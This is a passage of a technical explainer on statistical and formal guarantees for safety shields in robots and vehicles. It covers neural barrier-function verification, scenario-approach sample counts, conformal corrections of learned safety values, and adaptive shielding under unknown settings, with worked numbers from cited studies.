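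The first two terms are the rate at which $B$ changes under the best available control, and $\alpha$ is a positive number. The closer $B$ is to zero, the more slowly it is allowed to fall, and at zero it must not fall at all. The system can therefore stay where $B \geq 0$ forever.

For the car, $B = d - v^2/2b$ passes because, like the train's invariant, it stays constant under full braking. The 30 m rule corresponds to $B = d - 30$, which fails because at $d = 30$ m and $v = 20$ m/s it falls at 20 m/s, however hard the car brakes at that instant.

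For complicated systems, designers often train a neural network to serve as $B$, and then have to prove that the trained network meets the condition everywhere. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, divide the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. In each one, they replace every part of the condition with linear bounds. The gradient $\nabla B$ is the difficult part because it is a product of terms from all the layers. If $a$ and $b$ have lower bounds $\underline{a}$ and $\underline{b}$, then $(a - \underline{a})(b - \underline{b})$ can't be negative, so

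$$ab \geq \underline{a}\,b + a\,\underline{b} - \underline{a}\,\underline{b}$$

This replaces a product with a sum. The method repeats the step layer by layer and bounds $f$ and $g$ in a similar way. The result is a single linear function that is never greater than the left-hand side of the condition. A linear function on a triangle is lowest at a corner, so if it is at least zero at all three corners, the condition holds on the whole triangle. Corresponding upper bounds can prove that the condition fails. If neither test is conclusive, the program splits the triangle at its longest edge and tests the pieces.

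Vertovec and colleagues verified all six of their test networks completely. Two networks with two layers of 64 units took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal, a solver that works with the exact formulas, took 11 and 30 minutes. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units took 145 seconds, and dReal ran out of time on it. The hardest case took 36 minutes and used 3 million regions. All this ran on an ordinary computer with an old graphics card. *SEEV* (2024) describes a fast exact check for networks of ReLU units. It took 3.3 seconds on one standard problem with a 512-unit network, while an earlier exact method took 631 seconds and dReal took more than three hours.

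The six test systems have only two to four state variables, and four of them have no control input, so a shield has no actions to choose between. The theorem also assumes that the control can change at any instant, whereas a shield that acts every tenth of a second needs extra margin.

The equations of motion are fixed and known in these tests, so each proof covers one setting. Treating the unknown parameters as extra state variables would cover more settings, but it would add dimensions to a problem that already needed 3 million regions. Some parameters can be covered with less computation, because the method uses only upper and lower bounds on $f$ and $g$. If a road's slope is unknown and affects only $f$, the designer can widen the bounds on $f$ to include every slope from 0 to 10%, so that one successful check covers them all. The shield doesn't need the slope as an input either, since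 the control that maximises the second term doesn't depend on $f$. But the wider bounds bring back the switching adversary, so the shield would brake earlier than necessary on a flat road.

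## What does checking a sample of settings prove?

ε-ProVe tests random points in a network's input space and infers from them how much of a region is safe. A designer can do the same with settings: draw some at random, check the shield in each, and infer how often it would fail in the rest. This takes neither a symbolic proof nor a merged model, and the number of checks doesn't depend on how many parameters a setting has.

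### The basic bound

Suppose the settings encountered in deployment follow some probability distribution over Θ. The designer doesn't need to know this distribution but must be able to draw independent settings from it, for example by measuring roads picked at random. The designer finishes the shield before drawing any settings, then checks whether it meets the stated safety level in each setting drawn.

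If the violation risk is $r$, each draw passes with probability $1-r$, and all $N$ draws pass with probability $(1-r)^N$. For a shield whose risk is above $\varepsilon$, this is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The designer therefore picks $N$ so that

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \leq \eta, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad N \geq \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}$$

If all $N$ draws pass, the designer can state with confidence $1-\eta$ that the violation risk is at most $\varepsilon$. A shield with a higher risk would have passed all $N$ draws with probability less than $\eta$.

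For $\varepsilon$ = 1% and $\eta$ = one in a million, $N$ is 1,375 draws. Raising the confidence to $\eta$ = one in a billion increases $N$ only to 2,062. Lowering the risk to $\varepsilon$ = 0.1%, with $\eta$ still at one in a million, increases it to 13,809.

With twenty optional rules, checking all of the delivery robot's settings one by one would take 545 years. Checking 1,375 randomly drawn settings at the same speed takes 23 seconds.

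### What 1,375 passes can hide

Suppose the robot fails only if its load, the slope and the wind each lie in one particular tenth of their range. If the draws are uniform and independent, these bad settings have a total weight of 0.1%. The probability that all 1,375 draws miss them is $0.999^{1375}$, or about 25%.

The designer's statement that the risk is at most 1% is still true. But if a company sends 10,000 robots to 10,000 different sites, about ten of them will work in a bad setting and may crash on every trip. An engineer who suspects that a combination is dangerous should test it on purpose. That test doesn't count towards the 1,375, because it isn't a random draw, but it can reveal a failure that random draws would probably miss.

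### Reusing the settings that shaped the shield

The derivation assumes that the shield does not depend on which settings are drawn. A shield that stores the right response for each of the 1,375 sampled roads and lets every action pass on any other road would break this assumption. It would pass all 1,375 checks, but its violation risk could be close to 100%. Repairing a shield after a failed check and retesting it on the same settings also breaks the assumption, though less severely.

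The simplest remedy is to draw a fresh sample for every attempt. With ten attempts, the chance that a bad shield passes at some point is at most $10\eta$, so the designer should start with a smaller $\eta$.

Fresh settings can be expensive, for instance if each one takes a day of test flights. The scenario approach, a branch of optimisation theory, lets a designer build and certify a shield with the same settings. Suppose a shield has one adjustable number, the distance at which it brakes, and the designer picks the shortest distance that is enough on all $N$ sampled roads. The worst road in the sample, the one that needs the longest distance, determines this choice. The violation risk exceeds $\varepsilon$ only if none of the $N$ draws came from the worst $\varepsilon$ of all roads, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With one adjustable number, reusing the settings therefore gives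 the same guarantee as testing on $N$ fresh ones.

With more adjustable numbers, more of the sampled settings can shape the result. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use a standard rule for $d$ adjustable numbers:

$$N \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\eta} + d\Big)$$

At $\varepsilon$ = 1%, each additional number in the design requires checking 200 more settings. The rule covers convex problems, in which any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, and even if the rule did apply, a network with 10,000 weights would require checking two million settings.

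A newer theorem bases the risk bound on the number of influential settings found after the optimisation, rather than on a worst case assumed in advance. A setting is influential if removing it alone would change the result. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) applies this theorem to policies optimised against 200 sampled settings, with 99.999% confidence. With one influential setting, the risk bound would be 5.6%. The policies depended on more than one, so most of the bounds were between 15% and 52%, although the policies missed the promised level on fewer than 10% of new settings.

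They also merged the 200 settings into an interval MDP and computed a policy for it. Almost every setting was influential because it supplied the lowest or highest value of some transition probability. Except in a toy example, the risk bound was 100%, which guarantees nothing, even though fewer than 2% of fresh settings failed.

One extreme setting can make a shield overcautious everywhere. The scenario approach lets the designer discard the $k$ worst settings and accept a higher risk bound. With one adjustable number, the new bound is the $\varepsilon$ that solves

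$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} = \eta$$

Discarding 5 of 1,375 settings raises the bound from 1% to 1.8%. The higher bound accounts for the discarded settings, which are known cases in which the shield may fail. The same formula applies to a finished shield that fails 5 of 1,375 fresh checks.

### Two layers of uncertainty

So far, each check has given a definite answer. But if a setting is one day's weather, the designer has to estimate how safe the drone was using only the flights made that day. The 2024 method of Schnitzer and colleagues deals with the uncertainty from both the limited number of settings and the limited data from each.

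They learn a policy from half of the sampled settings and certify it on the other half. In each of the $N$ certification settings, they count the transitions in trial runs and build an interval MDP that contains the true MDP except with probability $\gamma$. The policy's worst performance in this interval MDP is a lower bound on its true performance in that setting. The smallest of the $N$ lower bounds is the guaranteed performance.

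With $N$ = 300 and $\gamma$ = 0.0001, there is a 3% chance that at least one of the lower bounds is wrong. That is already more than the total error of 1% that they allow, so the theorem can't require all 300 to be right. It tolerates up to $j$ wrong ones:

$$\eta = \sum_{i=j+1}^{N} \binom{N}{i} \gamma^i (1-\gamma)^{N-i} \;+\; \sum_{i=0}^{j} \binom{N}{i} \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

The first sum is the chance that more than $j$ lower bounds are wrong. The second is the chance that the sample is misleading even if we ignore its $j$ worst settings. With $j$ = 2, the first sum falls to about four in a million, and the risk bound is about 2.7%. If the performance in each setting were known exactly, the bound would be 1.5%.

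The table shows the four benchmarks that measure performance as a probability. In the Firewire benchmark, a model of a communication protocol, a lower probability is better. Schnitzer and colleagues measured the risk on 1,000 fresh settings.

| Benchmark | States | Worst true value in sample | Guaranteed value | Risk bound | Measured risk | Risk bound / measured risk, 10 worst discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
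| Drone in wind | 4,096 | 0.711 | 0.710 | 2.7% | 0.3% | 7.5% / 5.7% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 303 | 0.595 | 0.590 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 7.5% / 4.6% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 411 | 0.785 | 0.777 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 7.5% / 3.3% |
| Firewire | 80,980 | 0.195 | 0.197 | 5.5% | 0.4% | 14.6% / 8.1% |

The guaranteed values are close to the true ones but not high. On all but 2.7% of days, the drone has at least a 71% chance of reaching its target without crashing, so it may still fail on more than a quarter of its flights. Getting the values this close also took up to a million trial runs in each setting.

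In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) run the policy many times in each setting and calculate a lower bound directly from the number of successes, without using an interval MDP. Their method therefore also works for continuous states and for settings that differ in the task itself. On a grid world, it gave tighter guarantees than the 2024 method from the same data. The gap widened on a larger grid because the older method must divide its confidence among more transitions.

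They also tested simulated running robots of varying mass and size, and a robot that had to follow a formula specifying which zones to visit and which to avoid. In every case, the certified share of settings stayed below the share they estimated from ten million runs.

Trial runs alone can't easily establish a high safety level. If none of 1,000 runs in a setting fails, the lower bound on the success probability there is 99.1%, at the confidence that Schnitzer and colleagues used for each setting. To reach 99.99%, the designer would need about 92,000 runs without a failure in every setting. Checking only a sample of settings weakens the guarantee further. If 200 sampled settings each had 1,000 runs without a failure, the 2026 theorem would guarantee the 99.1% bound for about 93% of settings.

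Running the policy once in each setting is simpler. After one perfect run in each of 1,375 settings, the basic bound gives the next run, in a new setting, at most a 1% chance of failing. But that chance is an average over settings, so the system may still fail every time in a few of them.

### From policies to shields

Both methods certify a policy. A shield together with one particular controller is also a policy, so the theorems apply to that pair.

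A guarantee for every controller needs a harder check in each setting. The designer has to find the highest failure probability that any controller could cause with the actions the shield allows. If the MDP is available, this is a routine calculation in which an adversary chooses among the allowed actions. In an interval MDP, the adversary also chooses the transition probabilities. The rest of the argument stays the same because it uses only one number per setting. The 2026 method doesn't extend in this way because its trial runs need a controller, and testing many controllers doesn't give a guarantee for untested ones.

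A certificate for a shield that receives θ as an input also depends on the shield receiving the right θ. A similar problem appeared when Rickard and colleagues compared their policies with an earlier method that computes a separate policy for each setting. That method guarantees, with a 5.6% risk of error, that a good enough policy exists for a new setting. But when they planned a drone's flight for one random setting and flew the drone in another, the flight missed the promised level in 75% to 80% of cases.

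A shield can also draw samples while it runs, as Bastani, Li and Xu (2021) describe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*. Before allowing an action, their shield simulates the action followed by a backup policy, under many random sequences of disturbances. It allows the action only if the backup policy reaches a safe resting state in every simulation. The number of simulations comes from the basic bound, so limiting the risk to 1% per step with 99.9999% confidence takes 1,375 simulations.

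But over 100 steps, risks of 1% per step can add up to 100%. Bastani and colleagues bound the risk of a whole run by reducing the permitted risk at each step so that the sum stays within the limit. With a limit of 1% for the run, the hundredth step would need about 39 million simulations. The researchers expect practical systems to use a constant risk per step and do without the guarantee for the whole run. The method normally samples disturbances within one setting, but it can also sample unknown parameters if the designer has a probability distribution for them.

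### Correcting a learned safety value function

For a system with ten state variables, a grid can't hold the safety value function, so designers often train a neural network to approximate it. The network may then rate a doomed state as safe. Conformal prediction uses the network's errors on fresh data to calculate a correction. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, apply it as follows:

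1. Collect $n$ states that played no part in the training. From each state $x_i$, run the fallback policy and record the safety value $y_i$ that it actually achieves.
2. Calculate how much the network $\hat{V}$ overestimated each one, $s_i = \max(0,\ \hat{V}(x_i) - y_i)$.
3. Sort these scores and let $q$ be the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest.
4. Let the shield use $\hat{V}(x) - q$ instead of $\hat{V}(x)$.

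With 99 states and $\alpha$ = 5%, $q$ is the 95th smallest score. If a new state comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being at most $q$, in which case the corrected value doesn't overestimate the state's safety.

The argument requires the 100 states to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It requires no assumptions about the network or the physics, which makes it attractive when the dynamics are unknown. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) addresses this case by combining conformal prediction with reachability analysis.

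The 95% is an average over possible sets of 99 states and over the states themselves. An unlucky set gives a correction that is too small, and there is a 2.5% chance that the true figure is below 90%. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a version with a stated confidence. It keeps only the states whose learned value exceeds a threshold, and chooses the threshold so that, with confidence $1-\beta$, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states it keeps are unsafe. Averaging over states can also hide where the errors are. Most states may be far from danger, and the errors may all lie near the edge of the safe set, where the shield has to be right.

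In both versions, the designer also has to draw a new setting for each state to cover a family of settings, because ten thousand states from one setting are still only one draw from Θ.

Tabbara and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that overtakes one vehicle while another approaches. Without a shield, the car crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 trials. They trained five safety value functions that differed only in their random starting weights and corrected each one with $\alpha$ = 6%. With the five resulting shields, the failure rates ranged from 2% to 22%.

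The shield with the 22% had the largest correction. It intervened so early that its fallback policy had to act in states that were rare in its training, where it sometimes steered the car into danger. The correction changed which states the car visited, so those states were no longer exchangeable with the ones used to calculate the correction.

A combination of all five failed in 4% of trials. The combination allows an action if any one of the five corrected values is positive, so the 6% allowances could add up to 30%. Tabbara and colleagues therefore test the finished system again on fresh, complete runs, which include every effect of the shield on the car's route. If no run fails, this second test gives exactly the basic bound. Two failures in 50 runs, as here, are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%, at 95% confidence.

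### Adaptive conformal inference

If conditions keep changing, a correction from old data may no longer be large enough. Adaptive conformal inference updates the correction after every prediction. It replaces the fixed $\alpha$ by a value $\alpha_t$ that changes with each result:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \kappa\,(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the last prediction was too optimistic and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa$ is a small step size. Each miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which makes the next correction larger, and each success raises it slightly. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the correction becomes infinite, so the next prediction can't miss. If $\alpha_t$ rises above one, the method offers no valid prediction and counts a miss. This keeps $\alpha_t$ between $-\kappa$ and $1+\kappa$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps then gives

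$$\Big|\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\,\Big| \leq \frac{1+\kappa}{\kappa T}$$

With $\alpha$ = 5%, $\kappa$ = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the share of misses lies between 4% and 6%. The proof uses no probability, so this holds for any sequence of conditions, even one an opponent has chosen.

A long-run average is a weak guarantee for a shield, because one miss can be a crash that later caution doesn't undo. The update also requires checking after each step whether the prediction was too optimistic, and the shield can observe what the fallback would have achieved only by using it. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 5%, six misses in a row make the correction infinite, and the shield then rejects everything the controller proposes until $\alpha_t$ recovers.

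### Checking globally, then locally

Smith and colleagues verify a learned value function partly at the design stage and partly during flight. Their simulated drone has to overtake an opponent and pass through a gate first, without entering the air the opponent pushes down. The two drones together have 12 state variables.

Before the race, the program draws 158 pairs of nearby starting states and applies the same controls to both states in each pair. The largest distance between paired flights at each later time shows how far nearby flights can drift apart. The program subtracts a margin for this drift so that it can extend the result of one simulated flight to the states around its starting point. This gives a cautious global safe region.

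During the race, the drone often leaves this region although it could still fly safely. The program then draws 158 states from a ball around the nearest point on the region's boundary and simulates a flight from each. If any flight fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude the failure and draws a new batch. When every flight in a batch succeeds, the ball becomes a local safe region. If the drone is outside both regions, a model-based controller tries to steer it back.

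Over 500 starting states, this system won safely more often than any of the methods it was compared with, but its guarantees are modest. Smith and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ = 10% because a smaller value would have needed too many simulations during the flight. The global calculation also bounds the drift at each time separately, while a safe flight depends on the drift at up to 30 times at once. If each time counts as an adjustable number, their rule requires about 740 pairs instead of 158. The local test has a similar gap because it may try several balls before one passes, and Smith and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work.

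The model-based controller, which has no guarantee, ran in 38% of steps. A full decision took 126 milliseconds on average, longer than the 100 milliseconds between control steps, so the method was still too slow for a real race on the computer used.

### A small missed region can be far away

A sample can also show where a system might go. The designer simulates many runs, marks where they end and treats the area around these points as the reachable set. The usual guarantee limits the probability that a new run ends outside this area, but not how far outside it could end. If one pedestrian in a thousand steps into the road, 1,375 simulated pedestrians may all stay on the pavement.

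Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, calculate how many samples it takes to recover the reachable set to within a distance $r$. Let $n$ be the number of state variables, $R$ the size of the set of starting states, $T$ the duration and $L$ a limit on how fast nearby states can separate. They prove that if

$$N < \frac{1}{2^{n+1}} \Big(\frac{e^{LT} R}{r}\Big)^{n} \ln\frac{1}{2\delta}$$

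then every method that uses $N$ independent samples has an error above $r$ with a probability above $\delta$, for at least one system of this kind. Suppose $R$ is ten times $r$, $LT$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 5%. The formula then requires at least 210 samples for two state variables, 39,000 for four and 7.3 million for six. Doubling the duration raises the last figure to 2.9 billion. They also prove that a number of samples which grows in nearly the same way is enough to leave no part of the reachable set further than $r$ from a sample.

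The theorem applies to independent draws, so a program that searches for extreme outcomes might do better. Liu and colleagues tried this on simulated robot arms. With random sampling, halving the error took about 12 times as many samples for four state variables and about 65 times as many for eight. Targeted sampling reduced these factors to 7 and 23, but the number of samples needed still rose steeply with the number of variables.

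This doesn't contradict the basic bound, which needs 1,375 draws regardless of the number of parameters. That bound limits the weight of the bad settings but doesn't show where they are. A designer who wants every possible setting to be close to a tested one still has to test a grid of settings.

### When deployment differs from the sample

A guarantee based on random samples applies only to the distribution they were drawn from. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use a generative network to produce states that fail a strict safety certificate but pass a looser one. They then train the policy further on these states, which narrows the gap between the two certificates. They still assume that the sampled runs are representative of deployment. They call this assumption "trivial", but in practice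 it is often the hardest one to meet. Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) leave to future work the case where the deployment distribution differs from the sampled one.

If we know something about how deployment differs from the sample, we can adjust the bound, much as for FEARL. The violation risk in deployment is at most $D\varepsilon$ if no group of settings is more than $D$ times as likely there as in the sample. For example, if icy roads make up 1% of the sample but 10% of winter traffic, $D$ can be 10, and a bound of 1% becomes 10%. The shield might fail in every setting of a kind that the sample never included, so if 2% of deployments are of such a kind, the bound rises from 1% to about 3%.

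A designer can prepare for such changes by sampling evenly from a wide range, but this can require many more draws. If deployment uses only half the range of each of six parameters, $D$ is 64. To keep the risk in deployment below 1%, the designer must then show that the risk over the wide range is below 0.016%, which takes about 88,000 draws instead of 1,375.

No value of $D$ helps against an opponent who chooses the setting, for example by placing obstacles where the shield handles them badly. Even if the bad settings have a weight of one in a million, an opponent who finds one can use it every time. Protecting against such an opponent requires a claim about every setting, which a symbolic proof or a sound merged model can provide but a random sample can't.

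## Can a shield adapt once it learns which setting it is in?

A shield that identifies its setting during operation can drop the precautions that only other settings require. Sensors can detect some settings directly, as when an obstacle comes within range. The shield has to infer others, such as a robot's load or a pedestrian's destination, from how the robot or pedestrian moves, and it may get them wrong.

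### One shield per rule

The dynamic shields that Corsi and colleagues introduced in 2025 handle safety rules that come to light during operation. Each rule has its own prepared shield, and at runtime a program combines those for the rules in force:

1. In each state, it keeps only the actions that all of these shields allow.
2. It runs the deletion procedure on what remains, starting with the states that now have no action left.

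To see why the second step is necessary, suppose a small aircraft flies up a valley that splits in two. It has room to turn round before the split but not at the split itself. One rule closes the left branch and another closes the right. Under either rule alone, the aircraft may fly up to the split, because the other branch is open. With both rules in force, the two shields have no action in common at the split. The second step deletes this state and blocks the actions that lead to it, so the aircraft turns round in time.

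Starting from the actions that all the single-rule shields allow gives the same combined shield as computing it from scratch, provided each single-rule shield allows every action that is safe under its rule. An action that one of them blocks then can't be safe under all the rules together. In practice, the method divides continuous states into grid cells, which makes every shield somewhat cautious, so some safe actions are blocked. The combined shield blocks those actions too, but it is still sound.

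In one test, Corsi and colleagues divide the area around a robot into a 20 by 20 grid of squares, any of which may contain an obstacle. They need to prepare 400 shields, rather than the $2^{400}$ (about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$) needed to have one for every combination of rules.

Another approach is to compute a new shield from scratch whenever the rules change. Combining prepared shields is faster because the single-rule shields have already ruled out many of the model's transitions. With fewer transitions left, each round of deletion takes less time and fewer rounds are needed.

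Corsi and colleagues tested this on a simulated car-like robot with three state variables, two for position and one for heading. Preparation took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. They ran 70 random navigation tasks on each grid. Combining the shields took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average. This was up to five times faster than computing a shield from scratch, with the largest advantage on the finest grid. The robot never hit an obstacle, as the method guarantees.

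These times are still too long for the robot in the test, which chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds. At full speed, it would take 2.5 seconds to reach the edge of the area it could see, so a real robot would often have to wait for its shield.

A shield can also save time by analysing only the states that the system can reach within a fixed number of steps, but it has to look far enough ahead. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs five seconds and 50 m to stop. A shield that looked only two seconds ahead would not detect a collision with a barrier 45 m away, even though the car could no longer stop in time.

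### Handing over to the next shield

A new obstacle makes the safe set smaller, so a new rule can come too late. If an obstacle first becomes visible 40 m ahead of this car, the car is already outside the new shield's safe set, and no safe action is available. Each shield therefore has to leave the system in a state that the next shield can handle, whatever the next rule is. The train shields of Feng and colleagues don't have this problem, because their measurements only tighten bounds, which makes the safe set larger.

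For navigation, Corsi and colleagues solve the handover problem by assuming that everything the robot can't see is an obstacle. They surround the visible area with an artificial fence, and the shield allows only actions after which the robot could stay inside the fence forever. As the robot moves, it sees part of the area behind the fence and gains whatever space is free there. Any obstacles it finds there don't reduce its room, because the shield had already treated that area as closed.

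For a car, this means always driving slowly enough to stop within the visible distance. With 50 m of visibility, the speed limit is 20 m/s if the brakes can slow the car at 4 m/s², and 14 m/s if they can slow it at only 2 m/s². Corsi and colleagues expect the fence to reduce performance only slightly, since distant obstacles hardly affect what a shield does. That is plausible for a slow robot with good sensors, but less plausible for a fast car in fog.

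The visible area moves with the robot, so a strip behind the robot drops out of view. The handover argument therefore works only if the shield remembers what was in that strip or has an escape route that doesn't cross it. It also works only for stationary obstacles. A cyclist could ride out from behind the fence and hit a robot that had kept to its side of the fence. Corsi and colleagues leave moving obstacles to future work. They also report that the robot sometimes got stuck.

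### Describing a setting with a few coefficients

No sensor reads off a robot's friction or the wear in its joints, but both affect how the robot responds to commands. Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, infer them from recent movements with a function encoder. This model consists of several neural networks $g_1, \dots, g_k$, called basis functions, whose weighted sum predicts the next state:

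$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} b_j\, g_j(s_t, a_t)$$

The networks learn from simulated runs in many settings and then stay fixed. Only the coefficients $b_1, \dots, b_k$ differ between settings. During operation, the program picks the coefficients that minimise the squared errors over the transitions it has observed so far:

$$\min_{b}\ \sum_{i} \Big\|\, s_{i+1} - \sum_{j} b_j\, g_j(s_i, a_i) \Big\|^2$$

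This only requires solving $k$ linear equations with $k$ unknowns, which takes very little time. For the main tests, three basis functions were enough.

Suppose a single basis function predicts how much a car's speed changes in a tenth of a second on a normal road. It gives −0.4 m/s for full braking and −0.2 m/s for half braking. On today's road, the observed changes are −0.21 and −0.09. The best coefficient is

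$$b = \frac{0.4 \times 0.21 + 0.2 \times 0.09}{0.4^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.51$$

The brakes are therefore about half as strong as usual, and the model can now predict the effect of any other braking command. If the car had not braked since the start of the trip, both sums would be zero, and the function encoder could not determine the coefficient or identify the brake problem.

The coefficients are a latent representation of the setting, a short vector of numbers with no fixed physical meaning that contains what the model needs. The policy receives them as an extra input, so it can adapt without retraining. In unfamiliar settings, the function encoder predicted the next state about as accurately as two models that Kwon and colleagues had given the true parameters. It also led to higher rewards and fewer violations than a transformer (a more general kind of network) that compressed the recent history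 into a vector.

### From a prediction to a decision

Let $m$ be the robot's distance from the nearest danger zone. At each step, the shield does the following:

1. It compares $m$ with a fixed distance, 0.275 in the main tests. If $m$ is greater, it lets the policy act without further checks.
2. Otherwise it draws several candidate actions from the policy, for example ten.
3. The function encoder predicts the next state for each candidate, and with it the next distance $\hat{m}$.
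4. Each candidate gets the score $\hat{m} - 2\Gamma_t$, where $\Gamma_t$ is the current error margin.
5. The shield picks at random among the best candidates with a positive score. If there are none, it takes the candidate with the highest score.

Adaptive conformal inference sets the margin $\Gamma_t$, widening it after large prediction errors and narrowing it after small ones. The target is for the error to exceed $\Gamma_t$ in at most 2% of steps. The score subtracts the margin twice because the predictions for the robot and the obstacle may both be off by that much. If the predicted distance is 30 cm, the action counts as safe with a margin of 10 cm but not with one of 20 cm.

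The first check is sound only if the robot can't cover the fixed distance in one step in any setting. A more serious weakness is that the shield looks only one step ahead. At 20 m/s with 0.1-second steps, it would let a car continue until the barrier was about 2 m away. Kwon and colleagues suggest predicting several steps for complex tasks, but their main design relies on training to prevent long-term danger, using an extra term in the objective to penalise actions that contribute a large part of the expected future violations. Long-term safety therefore depends on how well the policy learns, whereas the shields in the first section make no assumptions about the controller.

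### What the bound on violations covers

Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the cost rate, the share of steps in which the robot breaks a safety rule over an infinitely long run:

$$\text{cost rate} \leq \delta + \bar{\varepsilon}\,(1-\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted share of large prediction errors, 2% in the tests, and $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is the long-run share of steps in which no action has a positive score. If the shield finds an action with a positive score, a violation requires a large prediction error, which has a probability of at most $\delta$. If it finds none, the proof treats a violation as certain. The shield finds no such action at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon_t$, so the probability of a violation at that step is at most $\delta(1-\varepsilon_t) + \varepsilon_t$. Averaging over all steps gives the bound.

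If a safe action is always available, the robot breaks a rule in at most 2% of steps, or 20 steps in an episode of 1,000. The bound rises to 11.8% if no safe action is available in a tenth of the steps, and to 51% if none is available in half of them.

Under the theorem, the bound holds for some $\bar{\varepsilon}$ between 0 and 1, but the method doesn't limit $\bar{\varepsilon}$ in advance. If $\bar{\varepsilon} = 1$, the bound is 100%, which holds for any robot. With a wider error margin, fewer errors exceed the margin, but fewer actions have a positive score, so lowering the first term can raise the second. The proof also assumes that the shield draws enough candidates to find a safe action whenever one exists. With ten candidates it may miss one, and the steps where this happens must also count towards $\bar{\varepsilon}$.

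The other assumption is that prediction errors are calibrated, meaning that at every step the error has at least a 98% chance of staying within $\Gamma_t$. Adaptive conformal inference guarantees this only on average over the long run. That is nearly enough to bound the cost rate, because every violation still requires either a large error or a missing safe action. The cost rate is therefore at most $\delta + \bar{\varepsilon}$.

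But the bound applies to a long-run average, and an episode may be short. According to the formula for adaptive conformal inference, with a step size of 0.01, the share of large errors over 900 steps can exceed the target by up to 11 percentage points. In the first 100 steps of each episode, when the shield has the least information about the new setting, it applies no error margin because it is still collecting the data to calculate one. The bound doesn't account for these steps, because a fixed number of steps doesn't affect an average over infinitely many.

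### Tests with altered robots

Kwon and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A simple "point" robot and a car had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles without entering forbidden areas. In each episode, the researchers scaled gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction. The multipliers ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 during training, and from 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 in the final tests. Three of the four tasks also had two extra hazards in the final tests.

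The table shows the share of steps with a violation near the end of training, averaged over three runs. The first column is for PPO-Lag, a standard algorithm that raises the penalty for violations until they become rare enough. PPO-Lag received the true parameters as inputs. The last column is for the complete method with ten candidate actions.

| Task | PPO-Lag | With the new training objective | With the new objective and the shield |
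|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 3.35% | 2.79% | 2.86% |
| Point, button | 2.94% | 2.44% | 2.87% |
| Point, push | 1.15% | 0.59% | 0.92% |
| Point, circle | 13.38% | 2.15% | 2.42% |
| Car, goal | 3.36% | 3.60% | 3.79% |
| Car, button | 3.58% | 3.78% | 3.35% |
| Car, push | 1.14% | 0.99% | 1.12% |
| Car, circle | 2.57% | 1.74% | 1.01% |

The complete method had fewer violations than PPO-Lag in seven of the eight tasks, but the training objective accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the shield to that objective reduced violations in two tasks and increased them in six, although many of these differences are within the variation between runs. When Kwon and colleagues added the complete method to another algorithm, RCPO, violations fell in four tasks and rose in four.

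Using more candidate actions didn't consistently help either. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to large prediction errors, which widen the margin and can also give a dangerous action a good score.

In the unfamiliar settings, the complete method consistently balanced reward and violations well, while the other algorithms tended to do well on only one of the two. A separate test used a two-legged running robot with a speed limit and 14 hidden parameters, such as the lengths of its body parts. The method achieved a better balance than RCPO in this test, even though RCPO received the true parameters.

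The shield needs little computing time. It ran the full check in 6% to 23% of steps and added at most 14% to the time per episode. All the tests were in simulation, and Kwon and colleagues leave tests on physical robots to future work.

### When the unknown is another person's intention

A driver who sees someone at the edge of the road has to guess whether and where that person will cross. A filter that guards against every possible movement may never let the car pass. In 2023, Hu and four co-authors proposed belief-space filters that use such guesses. The filter's state includes the physical positions and a belief, which gives a probability for each hypothesis about the other person.

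*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) uses the example of a car that meets someone who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider, heading for any of nine places. A pedestrian moves across the road at up to 2 m/s and a rider at up to 8 m/s. After each observed movement, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that movement under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one.

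The filter ignores a hypothesis once its probability falls below a threshold, which is 20% for the choice between pedestrian and rider. Suppose the two are equally likely at first, and the person then moves in a way that is five times as likely for a pedestrian. The probability of a rider drops from 50% to 17%, so the filter then guards only against speeds of up to 2 m/s.

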